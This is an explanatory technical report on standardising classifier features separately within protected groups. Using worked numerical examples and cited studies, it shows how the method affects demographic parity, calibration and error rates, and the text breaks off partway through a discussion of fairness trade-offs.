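# Standardising features separately within protected groups: what it fixes and what else it changes in a classifier

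## What is group-wise standardisation, and what is it meant to fix?

Group-wise standardisation prepares data about people before a computer program uses it to sort them. It replaces each measurement, such as a test mark, with a number for how far the person is above or below the average of their own group, such as their sex or race. The aim is to stop average differences between groups from leading to different decisions about their members. The idea is older than machine learning. American employers and agencies scored job tests within racial groups until Congress banned the practice in 1991, and lung clinics have long compared patients with norms for their own race.

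A classifier is a program that takes in several facts about a person, called features, and returns a guess about something unknown, such as whether a loan applicant will repay. Most classifiers first combine the features into one number, the score, and then compare it with a cut-off. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, uses body mass index as an example. The features are height and weight, the score is weight divided by the square of height, and the cut-off for predicting diabetes might be 30. In machine learning, a procedure called training fits the formula for the score to past cases whose outcomes are known.

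A protected group is a set of people whom law or ethics protects from discrimination based on a trait they share. The Stanford MSE 125 course chapter *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* lists race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, age and disability as protected traits in the United States, though the exact list depends on the statute.

### The two formulas

Features come in different units, and many training procedures behave badly when one feature runs from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 100,000. The ordinary remedy is pooled standardisation:

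z = (x − μ)/σ

Here x is the person's value, μ is the mean of the whole population and σ is its standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely the values spread around the mean. A result of +1 means the person's value is one SD above the mean. OpenML's *Standardize features by removing the mean and scaling to unit variance* documents a software tool that computes the mean and SD once, on the training data, and stores them for converting later cases.

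Group-wise standardisation changes only the yardstick:

z = (x − μ_g)/σ_g

The subscript g stands for the person's own group, so +1 now means one standard deviation above that group's average. The stored values of μ_g and σ_g are the reference statistics. Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021) compared the two formulas in *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning*, a study of automated job interviews. They standardised the features over all participants before training one set of models, and separately for men and women before training another.

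Analysts can choose which reference group supplies the mean and standard deviation. Psychologists who screen for dementia often use people of the same age and education as the patient who have no impairment. *On the choice of using raw or demographically-corrected scores* (González-Pérez, Stensrud and Piccininni, 2026) sets out this variant in full. The patient's standardised score then shows how far they are from the average for that unimpaired group.

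The rest of this report uses an invented example. A test has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10 in group A, and a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 8 in group B. The groups are equal in size, and the marks in each follow a normal (bell-curve) distribution. The combined marks have a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 10.34, which is larger than either group's because it also reflects the difference between the group means.

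Pooled standardisation turns a mark of 58 into (58 − 55)/10.34 = +0.29 for a member of either group. Group-wise standardisation turns it into (58 − 60)/10 = −0.2 for a member of A, slightly below that group's mean, and (58 − 50)/8 = +1.0 for a member of B, well above that group's mean.

| Rule | Mark needed in A | Mark needed in B | Selected from A | Selected from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw mark above 60 | 60 | 60 | 50% | 10.6% |
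| Group-wise z above 0.5 | 65 | 54 | 30.9% | 30.9% |

With 1,000 people in each group, the raw rule selects about 606 people and the group-wise rule about 617, but the group-wise rule selects about 190 fewer people from group A and about 200 more from group B. Pooled standardisation would not have changed who is selected, because a raw 60 is a pooled z of 0.48 for everyone. Group-wise standardisation keeps everyone's rank within their own group but changes ranks between groups, so a member of A with 64 now fails while a member of B with 55 passes.

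### Why leaving out the group label is not enough

A simpler approach, called fairness through unawareness, is to delete the group label from the data and train the classifier on the rest. The example shows the limit of this approach, because the rule "select above 60" does not use the label and still selects members of A at nearly five times the rate of members of B. The mark itself carries information about the group, since about 92% of the people who score exactly 70 belong to A.

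The usual word for such a feature is *proxy*, which *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) defines as a feature that correlates with a protected attribute. Sharma (2026), who works in the lending industry, gives ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as examples in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*.

Features that are each only weakly related to group membership can reveal it when combined. *Classification* notes that visits to the website Pinterest had a small correlation with being female in the United States. The correlation was too small to identify anyone's sex, but a browsing history contains many such signals. Suppose two equally large groups differ by only 0.2 standard deviations on each of a hundred independent, normally distributed features. One feature can be used to guess the group correctly 54% of the time, and all hundred together raise that to 84%. If the group label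 would have helped to predict the outcome, a classifier trained without it tends to reconstruct it from the remaining features, and *Classification* describes the result as an essentially equivalent classifier.

In a Stanford MSE 125 example with 5,000 simulated people, predictions still differ between groups after the group label is removed. The outcome occurs for 49.9% of one group and 60.4% of the other. A model with the group label among its inputs predicts average probabilities that differ by 0.105 between the groups. A model with only a proxy, comparable to a ZIP code in a segregated city, predicts averages that differ by 0.147. The second model also lacks a direct measure of the ability that drives the outcome, so the wider gap can't be attributed to removing the label alone. By a linear approximation, removing only the label would have reduced the gap to about 0.04.

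Free text can also reveal protected traits. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 620 résumés with identical language skills and varied only the closing lines about community work and interests. Nine language models identified the intended ethnocultural background 75.7% of the time on average, and every time when the hints were plain. With the faintest hints, the rate ranged from 8.6% to 69%, depending on the model. Recoverability also depends on the trait. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found that gender was strongly recoverable from anonymised, gender-neutral German résumés, but ethnicity only weakly. These findings don't prove that a recoverable trait affects a decision. When Chen and Xiao had the models rate the same résumés for a job, any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was less than 0.13 points out of 100.

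### When the adjustment happens, and what it needs

*Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) sorts fairness methods by whether they change the data, the training process, or the finished model's outputs. Group-wise standardisation changes the data, so it can be used with any kind of classifier, which makes it easy to try.

But group-wise standardisation needs the group label that unawareness discards. Training requires each person's group to compute the reference statistics. Scoring a new applicant requires it too, because a mark of 58 could become −0.2 or +1.0 depending on the group. *Score Normalization for Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition* (2024) describes the same requirement in a system that compares photographs. The system stores a mean and a standard deviation for each demographic group, and the paper says the method's only disadvantage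 is that the operator must know which group's figures to apply.

The classifier itself can still run without the group label. In *A Canonical Data Transformation for Achieving Inter- and Within-group Fairness*, Lazri, Brugere and colleagues (2023) suggest that a bank's compliance team, which holds the sensitive data, convert the features and pass only the converted values to the team that builds the model. Their conversion is more elaborate than subtracting a mean, but the arrangement would work equally well for group-wise standardisation. The group label would still affect every input, because the compliance team would use it to convert the features.

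### Three ways to measure fairness

Whether the adjustment makes a classifier fairer depends on what one measures, and three criteria come up throughout the literature.

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups. The adverse impact ratio is the lower selection rate divided by the higher one, and in American practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. In the example, the raw cut-off gives a ratio of 10.6/50 = 0.21, far from parity, while the group-wise cut-off gives 30.9/30.9 = 1. Lazri and colleagues distinguish parity at one cut-off from the stricter requirement of parity at all of them. The example meets the stricter requirement because the marks of both groups follow the same bell curve after conversion.

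Equalised odds requires both the true positive rate and the false positive rate to be the same in each group. The true positive rate is the share selected among people who really have the predicted outcome, and the false positive rate is the share selected among those who do not. Suppose 40 of 100 applicants in one group and 20 of 100 in another would do a job well. A classifier satisfies equalised odds if it selects 30 of the good workers and 6 of the rest from the first group, and 15 of the good workers and 8 of the rest from the second. The true positive rates are then equal (30/40 = 15/20 = 0.75), as are the false positive rates (6/60 = 8/80 = 0.10). But the classifier selects 36 people from the first group and 23 from the second, so it fails demographic parity.

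COMPAS, which informs bail decisions in Broward County, Florida, is the best-known real-world example of a score that fails equalised odds. Among defendants who were not rearrested within two years, it had rated 42.3% of Black defendants and 22.0% of White defendants as medium or high risk, according to figures computed in Stanford MSE 125.

A probability score is calibrated within groups if, among the people in each group who receive a score of p, a share p have the outcome. If 200 people in one group and 50 in another receive 0.7, then 140 people in the first group and 35 in the second should have the outcome. COMPAS, which scores defendants from 1 to 10, roughly meets a looser version of this condition, because about the same share of Black and White defendants at each score were later rearrested.

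Even a classifier that makes no errors fails demographic parity whenever the groups' base rates differ, as Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) point out in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*. A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom the predicted outcome is true. In the hiring case above, a perfect classifier would choose 40 people from one group and 20 from the other, a ratio of 0.5.

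### Why people use it

Some users believe that a feature suffers from measurement bias, a systematic error that shifts it for one group without any difference in what it is supposed to measure. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021) describes a hypothetical admissions officer who suspects that tutoring, rather than talent, has raised affluent applicants' marks, and who might subtract an amount that depends on wealth. A practical example is dementia screening, where people with little schooling tend to do poorly on the tests even when healthy. González-Pérez and colleagues cite earlier researchers who feared that clinicians would label many of these people demented because they lacked education.

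Kearns, Roth and Wu (2017), in *Meritocratic Fairness for Cross-Population Selection*, make the general case for judging people against their own population. A university hiring across several subfields cannot compare raw citation counts, because citation habits differ, so it compares each candidate's standing within their subfield. They suggest that the SAT, the American admissions test, might be treated the same way, because only advantaged groups may be able to afford preparation courses and repeated attempts. But they define quality as rank within one's own population, so anyone using their model has to justify the assumption that the top 5% of every group are equally good.

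If the test lowers every mark in B by ten points, the right correction is to add ten points to each. Group-wise standardisation instead adds twelve points to a 58 in B, putting it level with a 70 in A, and eight points to a 42 in B, putting it level with a 50 in A. This is correct only if the test also narrows the spread of B's marks. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* treats even the simple subtraction as ad hoc, and proposes that the officer state how likely each level of merit is, given the applicant's mark and wealth.

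Other users want equal outcomes, and their argument does not depend on the test being faulty. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) describes a selection method of this sort that treats effort as relative and holds each candidate to a threshold for their own group. In dementia screening, some defenders of corrected scores would accept lower overall accuracy in return for fewer false alarms among vulnerable groups.

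Both aims lead to the same adjustment when the whole gap between two groups is measurement error, but to different ones when some of the gap is real. Booth and colleagues give the example of a warehouse job that requires heavy lifting. Strength is a proxy for sex, but the job also requires it. Standardising strength separately for men and women would bring their selection rates together, but a man and a woman with the same z-score would be able to lift different weights, even though the job would require them to lift the same boxes.

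Group A could average 60 and group B 50 either because the questions were unfair to B or because B's members had learned less of the subject. A user can't tell which from the marks alone and needs evidence from outside the test, such as how members of A and B with equal marks later perform.

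## How does it remove differences between groups, and which differences does it leave?

Group-wise standardisation gives every feature the same average and the same spread in every group. It does this whether a gap in marks between groups comes from unfair questions or from real differences in learning. It does not change the correlations between features within a group or the shape of each feature's distribution, and group differences in either can still lead to different selection rates.

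### Why the average scores match

Most classifiers have several features, each with its own mean and SD in each group, so the group-wise formula needs a second subscript, j, for the feature:

z_j = (x_j − μ_gj)/σ_gj

Subtracting the same number from every value lowers the average by that number. Within group g, the average of x_j − μ_gj is therefore μ_gj − μ_gj = 0, and dividing by σ_gj leaves it at 0. Subtraction doesn't change the SD, but dividing every value by σ_gj also divides the SD by σ_gj, so the new SD is σ_gj/σ_gj = 1. This holds for any feature and any group, whether or not the values follow a bell curve.

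A linear score multiplies each standardised feature by a weight and adds the results to a constant b:

s = b + Σ w_j z_j

The symbol Σ means a sum over all the features. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even when the features are correlated, so the average score in every group is b + Σ (w_j × 0) = b.

*FairSSL* (2025) gives the general formula for two groups: the gap in their average linear scores is the sum, over all inputs, of each input's weight times the difference between the groups' averages on that input. Group-wise standardisation sets all of those differences to zero, so the gap is zero whatever weights training chose. The proof fails if the classifier also receives the group label as an input, because training can then give the label its own weight and move the average scores apart again.

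### One set of weights, a different rule for each group

Putting the formula for z_j back into the score shows what happens to the original measurements:

s = Σ (w_j/σ_gj) x_j + (b − Σ w_j μ_gj/σ_gj)

The first part contains the slopes, the amounts that one raw unit of each feature adds to the score. The last brackets contain the intercept, a fixed amount added to the score of everyone in the group. Both depend on g, so a classifier with one shared set of weights has become a separate rule for each group.

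In the running example (means of 60 and 50, SDs of 10 and 8), a weight of 1 and a constant of 0 give these rules:

- Group A: s = 0.1x − 6
- Group B: s = 0.125x − 6.25

The difference in score between two people from different groups with the same mark depends on the mark. It is 1.2 at a mark of 58 and 1.5 at a mark of 70, and it would be zero only at a mark of 10.

The adjustment also changes how far a strength on one feature can make up for a weakness on another. Suppose the classifier gives equal weight to the test and to an interview rating whose SD is 2 in both groups. One rating point then adds 0.5 to anyone's classifier score, which offsets five test marks in A (0.5/0.1) but only four in B (0.5/0.125).

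*Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (Tierny, Charpentier and Hu, 2025) derives group-specific slopes and intercepts for a closely related method, which standardises the finished linear score within each group rather than each feature. This multiplies all of a group's slopes by the same factor, so a rating point is worth the same number of test marks in every group.

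Khani and Liang (2020), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, consider a model that predicts a student's result from marks that measure knowledge imperfectly. Giving the model the group label lets it fit a separate intercept for each group, which brings each group's average error to zero. But two students with the same knowledge then receive different predictions if they belong to different groups.

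### Correlations within groups

Equal averages do not guarantee equal selection rates, because one group's scores can be more spread out than the other's. For two standardised features, the variance of the score (the square of its SD) is

w_1² + w_2² + 2 w_1 w_2 ρ_g

where ρ_g is the correlation between the two features in group g. Group-wise standardisation does not change ρ_g, because shifting and rescaling a feature has no effect on its correlation with another.

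Suppose both weights are 1, and the correlation is 0.2 in one group and 0.8 in the other. The variances are 2 + 0.4 = 2.4 and 2 + 1.6 = 3.6, so the SDs of the scores are 1.55 and 1.90. When the correlation is high, people who do well on one feature tend to do well on the other too, and more of them reach an extreme total. If the scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0, the selection rates are:

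| Cut-off | Selected, correlation 0.2 | Selected, correlation 0.8 | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 90.2% | 85.4% | 0.95 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 25.9% | 29.9% | 0.87 |
| 2 | 9.8% | 14.6% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 5.7% | 0.46 |

Every row has the same average scores, yet at a cut-off of 2 the adverse impact ratio is already below the American warning level of 0.8. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) make the same point with simulated data in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*. Shifting a linear classifier's dividing line without tilting it changed the gap in selection rates but not the gap in average scores.

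Someone who will use only one cut-off may need parity only at that cut-off. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) proposes methods for requiring parity at chosen points, such as the median or the cut-off in use. Requiring it only at those points can hide unfairness elsewhere, according to the paper, which also recommends checking errors and subgroups.

The direction of the remaining gap depends on the weights. If the second feature counts against a person, with a weight of −1, the variances become 2 − 0.4 = 1.6 and 2 − 1.6 = 0.4. A cut-off of 2 now selects 5.7% of the group with the low correlation and 0.08% of the group with the high one. An analyst therefore can't predict which group will benefit until training has set the weights.

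Small differences in correlation add up when there are many features. Suppose a hundred features have equal weights, and any two of them have a correlation of 0.05 in one group and 0.10 in the other. The SDs of the scores are then 24.4 and 33.0, and a cut-off that selects 5% of the first group selects 11.2% of the second. With only two features, the same correlations would give selection rates of 5% and 5.4%.

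Researchers face the same problem when they train a classifier on one source of data and use it on another. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Sun, Feng and Saenko, 2016) gives the example of Western films, in which "head" and "hat" tend to appear together because most people wear hats. Two collections of images can have a mean of 0 and an SD of 1 on every feature and still differ in such correlations, so the paper's method matches the correlations too.

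Olfat and Aswani (2017), in *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines*, tested how much the spread of scores matters. They trained linear classifiers with a limit on the gap between the groups' average scores, then added a penalty for differences in variance. On 200 simulated cases, the two groups' score distributions were still visibly different with the limit alone, but almost coincided with the penalty added.

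They also used data on 6,497 wines, with red and white as the groups, and on 1,000 German loan applicants, grouped by whether they rented or owned their homes. They measured the largest selection gap at any cut-off. A small penalty on the variance difference often narrowed this gap and improved accuracy, while a large one generally narrowed the gap but reduced accuracy. These results show that matching averages can leave a gap worth removing, but they don't measure how large a gap group-wise standardisation leaves, because Olfat and Aswani constrained training and did not convert the features.

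### Skewed features and yes/no features

Subtracting the mean and dividing by the SD can shift a curve and stretch or squeeze it, but can't make a lopsided curve symmetrical. Suppose a standardised feature has a mean of 0 and an SD of 1 in both groups, but follows a bell curve in the first and has a long upper tail in the second, as incomes often do. If the second group follows an exponential distribution, a standard model of such a tail, 36.8% of its members are above their group's average, compared with 50% of the first group. A cut-off of 0.5 selects 30.9% of the first group and 22.3% of the second, while a cut-off of 2 selects 2.3% of the first and 5.0% of the second. Replacing each value with the person's rank in their own group would remove this difference.

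Yes/no features are a more extreme case. Suppose 50% of group A and 10% of group B have a degree, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The SD is the square root of p(1 − p), where p is the share with a 1, so it is 0.5 in A and 0.3 in B. After group-wise standardisation, a degree counts as +1 in A and +3 in B, and no degree counts as −1 in A and −0.33 in B.

If this is the only feature, a cut-off of 0.5 selects everyone with a degree, which is 50% of A and 10% of B, as before the adjustment. A cut-off of 2 selects nobody from A and 10% of B. A cut-off of −0.5 selects 50% of A and all of B. Only a cut-off that selects everyone or no one gives equal selection rates. The four values are all different, so they also reveal each person's group.

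*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) reports the same limitation in a trained model. The researchers retrained part of a classifier with a penalty for differences between the groups' average scores among people with the same true outcome. The gap in error rates was 0.055 before retraining and between 0.06 and 0.08 afterwards. The researchers attribute this to the penalty leaving the rest of each group's score distribution unchanged.

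### Subtracting the mean and dividing by the SD

Group-wise standardisation combines two operations that an analyst could use separately. Centring subtracts the group's mean, and scaling divides by the group's SD.

Centring alone would make the average marks of A and B equal but leave their SDs at 10 and 8. A cut-off 15 marks above each group's mean would then select 6.7% of A (75 or more) but only 3.0% of B (65 or more). Adding scaling lowers the mark needed in B to 62, which selects 6.7% of both groups.

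Tierny and colleagues measure unfairness by how far each group's score distribution lies from a common average distribution. For normally distributed scores, their measure is the variance of the group means plus the variance of the group SDs. For the raw marks, with two groups of equal size, this is 25 + 1 = 26. Centring removes the 25 but leaves the 1, which comes from the difference in SDs. Because of that difference, a cut-off 15 marks above the mean still selects members of A at more than twice B's rate.

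Whether scaling also makes predictions more accurate depends on why the SDs differ. Suppose one mark's worth of true skill has the same effect on job performance in both groups, but a test can also contain noise, meaning random error that raises some marks and lowers others. Khani and Liang give the standard result for a single noisy feature: the best slope for a linear prediction shrinks by the factor

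variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of noise)

The table applies this formula to the running example. In each row the observed SDs are 10 in A and 8 in B, so scaling makes B's slope 10/8 = 1.25 times A's.

| Source of the SDs | Best slope in B ÷ best slope in A | Slope in B ÷ slope in A after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| No noise in either group | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Noise with an SD of 6 in A only | 1.56 | 1.25 |
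| Noise with an SD of 6 in both groups | 0.68 | 1.25 |

In the first row, B's smaller spread is real, so scaling exaggerates differences within B. A mark of 66 in B, 16 above B's mean, becomes +2 and ties with an 80 in A, 20 above A's mean. This hurts weaker members of B, because a 34, 16 below B's mean, ties with a 40 in A, 20 below A's mean. The exaggeration grows as B's spread shrinks. If B's SD were 1, one mark in B would count as much as ten in A.

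In the second row, true skill has an SD of 8 in both groups, but noise with an SD of 6 widens the SD of A's marks to 10 (8² + 6² = 10²). Scaling corrects for only part of this noise. Someone in A with a mark of 80 is 20 above the mean, and the best estimate of their true skill is 0.64 × 20 = 12.8 above it. Scaling treats them as 16 above, because it multiplies by the ratio of the SDs (0.8) rather than the ratio of the variances (0.64).

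Using the best prediction would undo parity. The predictions would have an SD of 6.4 in A and 8 in B, so a cut-off 10 above the mean would select 5.9% of A and 10.6% of B.

The third row is the worst case for scaling. If both groups' marks contain the same amount of noise, the noise makes up more of the variance in B, where people differ less in true skill. The best slope is therefore flatter in B, but scaling makes it steeper.

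### When selection rates match exactly

After group-wise standardisation, a linear score satisfies demographic parity at every cut-off if the features are jointly normal within each group and the groups have the same correlation matrix (the table of correlations between all pairs of features). Joint normality means that every weighted sum of the features follows a bell curve, which is fully determined by its mean and SD. Standardisation makes the groups' mean scores equal, and equal correlation matrices then make the SDs equal for any weights. Tierny and colleagues call equal means "weak" demographic parity and identical score distributions "strong" demographic parity.

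With one fixed set of weights, the gap can close even if the groups' correlation matrices differ. If three features have equal weights, only the sum of their three correlations matters, so correlations of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 could belong to different pairs of features in each group. But retraining the classifier could change the weights and bring the gap back.

Centring can also be the most accurate way to reach parity. Fukuchi and Sakuma (2022), in *Demographic Parity Constrained Minimax Optimal Regression under Linear Model*, assume normal, uncorrelated features with the same variance in every group. Their rule satisfies parity exactly while staying as close as possible to the best unrestricted prediction. It subtracts each group's feature means and rescales each group's slopes to a common overall size. If the true slopes are the same in every group, only the centring is needed. When variances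 or correlations differ between groups, the corresponding rule of Tierny and colleagues also divides the finished score by its SD, which would be 1.55 or 1.90 in the correlation example.

For nonlinear models, standardising separately within groups doesn't guarantee even equal average outputs. Logistic regression, one of the most common classifiers, uses an S-shaped curve to turn a linear score into a probability. With the same two score SDs as before and an average linear score of −2 in both groups, the average probabilities are 19.4% and 21.8%.

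A decision tree, which sorts people with a series of yes/no questions, can produce a wider gap in selection rates than a linear score. Suppose the tree selects anyone above their own group's average on both features. If the features are jointly normal, it selects 28.2% of the group with a correlation of 0.2 and 39.8% of the group with a correlation of 0.8, while a linear score with a cut-off of 0 selects 50% of each.

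*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that however many averages are matched between groups, some other function of the features will have a different average in each group, as long as the groups' data still differ in any way. Group-wise standardisation matches the averages of z_j and z_j² for each feature. In the correlation example, it leaves the average of z_1 × z_2 at 0.2 in one group and 0.8 in the other. A linear score can't use that product, but a nonlinear model can, and training will tend to make it do so if the product helps predict the outcome.

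Lohaus and colleagues trained classifiers on 1,000 people from Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income, while limiting the gap between groups' average scores. A tighter limit reduced the gap in selection rates for simpler models but made no difference for the most flexible ones. A flexible model can bring the averages together by changing the scores of a few people, without changing most of its decisions.

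To guarantee parity for every possible model, the standardised features must have the same joint distribution in all groups, including the shape of each feature's distribution and how the features vary together. Jointly normal features with equal correlation matrices meet this requirement, because their means, SDs and correlations fully determine their joint distribution. For other features, matching all the correlations would still leave any differences in shape, which a nonlinear model could use.

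## What happens to calibration and error rates?

Group-wise standardisation makes a classifier's probabilities more accurate and lowers its error rates when the gap between groups comes from faulty measurement. When the gap is real, it makes the probabilities less accurate and raises the error rates.

### One gap, two explanations

A simple model splits a person's measured value into three parts:

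x = t + d_g + e

Here t is the true value of what the test is meant to measure, d_g is an offset the measurement adds for everyone in group g, and e is random noise that averages zero. A group's average mark is therefore its average true value plus its offset.

In the running example, the ten-mark gap could be all real difference, all offset, or any mixture, such as six marks of real difference and four of offset. Testing more people would not show which, because the marks reflect only the sum of the two.

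Psychometricians, who study psychological and educational tests, use the word "bias" only for the offset. *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing* (Booth, Hickman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of height. A measure of height is biased if it gives different readings for a man and a woman of the same height. It is not biased just because it finds men taller than women on average, since men are taller on average.

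The problem remains when analysts look at single questions instead of total marks. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, review methods for finding questions that are harder for one group than for equally able members of another. They show that an analyst can raise a group's assumed average ability, and correspondingly raise the assumed difficulty of every question for that group, without changing the predicted answers.

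In one example, three of five questions are fair and the other two favour one group, by 0.6 and 0.8 on the model's scale. An analyst who wrongly assumes that the question with the 0.8 bias is fair will overestimate the group's ability by 0.8 and conclude that the three fair questions are biased against it. The data fit both explanations equally well. Identifying one question known to be fair would be enough to tell which is right. Without one, some methods rely on the assumption that most questions are fair and choose the explanation with the least total bias. That assumption fails if the whole test puts one group at a disadvantage, and a bias that is equal on every question cannot be detected from the test data alone.

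Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, name the two extreme assumptions. "What you see is what you get" means that the measured features closely match the true ones. "We're all equal" means that the groups have similar true abilities for the task. They argue that almost every proposed fairness method relies on some such assumption, usually without stating it. Anyone who standardises features by group to correct an error relies on "we're all equal" for every feature.

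### What outside evidence can settle

A later outcome can help separate the two explanations. Suppose a college admits people from both groups who scored 58, and then records who passes the course. If the test understates what members of B know, those who scored 58 know more than members of A with the same score, and a larger share of them should pass.

*Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges* reports that, at several highly selective American colleges, scores on the SAT and ACT admissions tests did not underpredict the first-year grades of students from less advantaged backgrounds. This counts against the idea that these students' scores need an upward correction, at least among those the colleges admit.

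Noise makes such comparisons harder to interpret. Suppose the gap between A and B is real, there is no offset, and noise with an SD of 6 affects both groups. The formula Khani and Liang use for a noisy feature then gives a best estimate of true skill of 58.7 for someone in A with a mark of 58, but only 53.5 for someone in B with the same mark. A 58 is well above B's average, so it is more likely to be partly due to luck. Members of B would then do worse later than members of A with the same mark, even though the test treats everyone alike. An offset of about five marks against B would cancel this effect and make later results match at 58, so equal results at equal marks are weaker evidence of a fair test than they seem.

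The outcome can also be biased. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of a group whose members are more likely than others to be arrested for the same crime, so arrest records exaggerate how often they reoffend.

A second instrument can measure the offset directly. For example, a pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, and an arterial blood sample gives a more reliable figure. *The accuracy of pulse oximetry in measuring oxygen saturation* pooled studies that compared the two. For Black patients, the oximeter read 1.52 percentage points too high on average (95% confidence interval 0.95 to 2.09), though the reviewers rated the evidence as low-certainty.

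An error of that size can hide dangerously low blood oxygen. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* describes a study of 10,001 hospital patients by Sjoding and colleagues. Oximeters showed 92–96% when arterial oxygen was below 88% nearly three times as often in Black patients as in White patients.

Using the blood samples, a hospital could correct the error by subtracting about 1.5 points from Black patients' readings. Group-wise standardisation might miss the error completely, because group averages alone don't show whether a measurement is biased. If the Black patients on a ward were sicker, and their true oxygen levels averaged 1.5 points lower, the oximeter would show the same average for both groups. Subtracting the group means would then leave the error in place.

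### When the difference is real

Suppose that success in a job depends on the raw mark in the same way in both groups. For a person with mark x, the log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are (x − 55)/5. A mark of 55 therefore gives log-odds of 0, or a 50% chance of success, and a mark of 60 gives log-odds of 1, or a 73% chance.

A model trained on raw marks can learn this rule, but one trained only on the group-wise z cannot, because the same z corresponds to different marks in A and B. The groups are equal in size and their z-scores follow the same bell curve, so half the people at any z belong to each group. The model's best prediction is therefore the average of the two groups' true probabilities at that z.

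| Group-wise z | Mark in A | Mark in B | True probability in A | True probability in B | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50 | 42 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 60 | 50 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 70 | 58 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 80 | 66 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The model is calibrated for the whole population. For example, 80% of all the people who receive a score of 0.80 succeed. Within each group, however, every score is wrong. Scores are too low for A and too high for B, and an analyst who checked only the overall figures would not notice.

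The errors affect decisions. Suppose an employer hires everyone whose predicted chance of success is above 0.5. The employer then hires people with marks above 55 if the model uses raw marks, or with z-scores above 0 if it uses group-wise scores.

| | Raw marks, A | Raw marks, B | Group-wise, A | Group-wise, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share hired | 69% | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| Share of those hired who succeed | 82% | 70% | 90% | 55% |
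| True positive rate | 88% | 56% | 69% | 82% |
| False positive rate | 35% | 12% | 15% | 34% |

Group-wise standardisation equalises hiring rates, but the share of correct decisions falls from 78% to 73%. Members of B who would succeed become much more likely to be hired and their counterparts in A less likely, so the gap in true positive rates shrinks from 32 points to 13 and now favours B. The gap in success rates among those hired grows from 12 points to 35. An employer who kept records would soon see that hires from B failed far more often, which could harm the group the adjustment was meant to help.

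Raw features don't guarantee calibration either. Khani and Liang prove that noise of the same size in both groups is enough to make a model without the group label err in opposite directions for the two groups. If the gap between A and B is real and the noise has an SD of 6, a linear model trained on raw marks would predict an average true skill of 58.3 for A instead of 60, and 51.7 for B instead of 50. Because of the noise, the model pulls every prediction towards the overall mean of 55, which is below A's average and above B's. Group-wise standardisation increases both errors by making the average prediction 55 in each group.

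Khani and Liang found the same pattern in real data. When they added noise to data on secondary-school students and on crime in American communities, the gap in errors between groups grew. It did not grow in data on law students, where the groups had similar averages and spreads.

### When the difference is measurement bias

Suppose instead that the test both lowers B's marks and narrows their spread, while true skill has the same distribution in both groups. The log-odds of success are 1.5z in each group, so a person with a z of 0 has a 50% chance of success and a person with a z of 1 has an 82% chance, whichever group they belong to.

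A model trained on group-wise scores is now calibrated in both groups. At any cut-off, the groups also have equal selection rates, true positive rates and false positive rates, so the model meets all three fairness criteria at once.

A model trained on raw marks without the group label does worse. A mark of 60 is average in A, where the true probability at that mark is 0.50, but 1.25 SDs above average in B, where it is 0.87. About 64% of the people with a mark of 60 belong to A, so the model averages the two probabilities in that proportion and predicts 0.63 for all of them. This is too high for A's members and too low for B's, and an employer who required a 70% chance would turn away people from B whose real chance was 87%.

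Both cases use the same marks and differ only in the link between marks and success. Lung function is a real example of a choice between the two, as doctors long disagreed about why average readings differ by race.

### What centring does to error rates

Another example shows the effect on errors alone. A blood test's results are normally distributed with an SD of 1, and average 2 for people with a disease and 0 for people without it. The test works equally well in two groups, but the disease affects 50% of one group and 20% of the other.

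If a doctor treats everyone with a reading above 1, the true positive rate is 84% and the false positive rate is 16% in both groups, so the rule satisfies equalised odds.

The average reading is 1.0 in the group with a base rate of 50% and 0.4 in the group with a base rate of 20%, only because fewer people in the second group are ill. Suppose the doctor subtracts each group's mean and treats everyone above 0. (Dividing by the SD would make no difference at this cut-off.) Nothing changes in the 50% group, but in the 20% group the cut-off falls to a raw reading of 0.4, which raises the true positive rate to 94.5% and the false positive rate to 34.5%. For every 1,000 people in that group, the doctor treats about 21 more who are ill and about 149 more who are not.

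Centring corrects the error rates if the gap between the group averages comes from measurement error instead. Suppose both groups have a base rate of 50%, but the machine reads 0.6 too low for one of them, so the averages are again 1.0 and 0.4. In the group with the faulty readings, a raw cut-off of 1 detects only 65.5% of the ill people and has a false positive rate of 5.5%. After centring, the cut-off detects 84% of the ill people in both groups, with a false positive rate of 16%.

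### Why the criteria conflict when base rates differ

No choice of features or formula could have avoided every problem in the examples with unequal base rates. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three requirements for a probability score:

- It is calibrated within groups.
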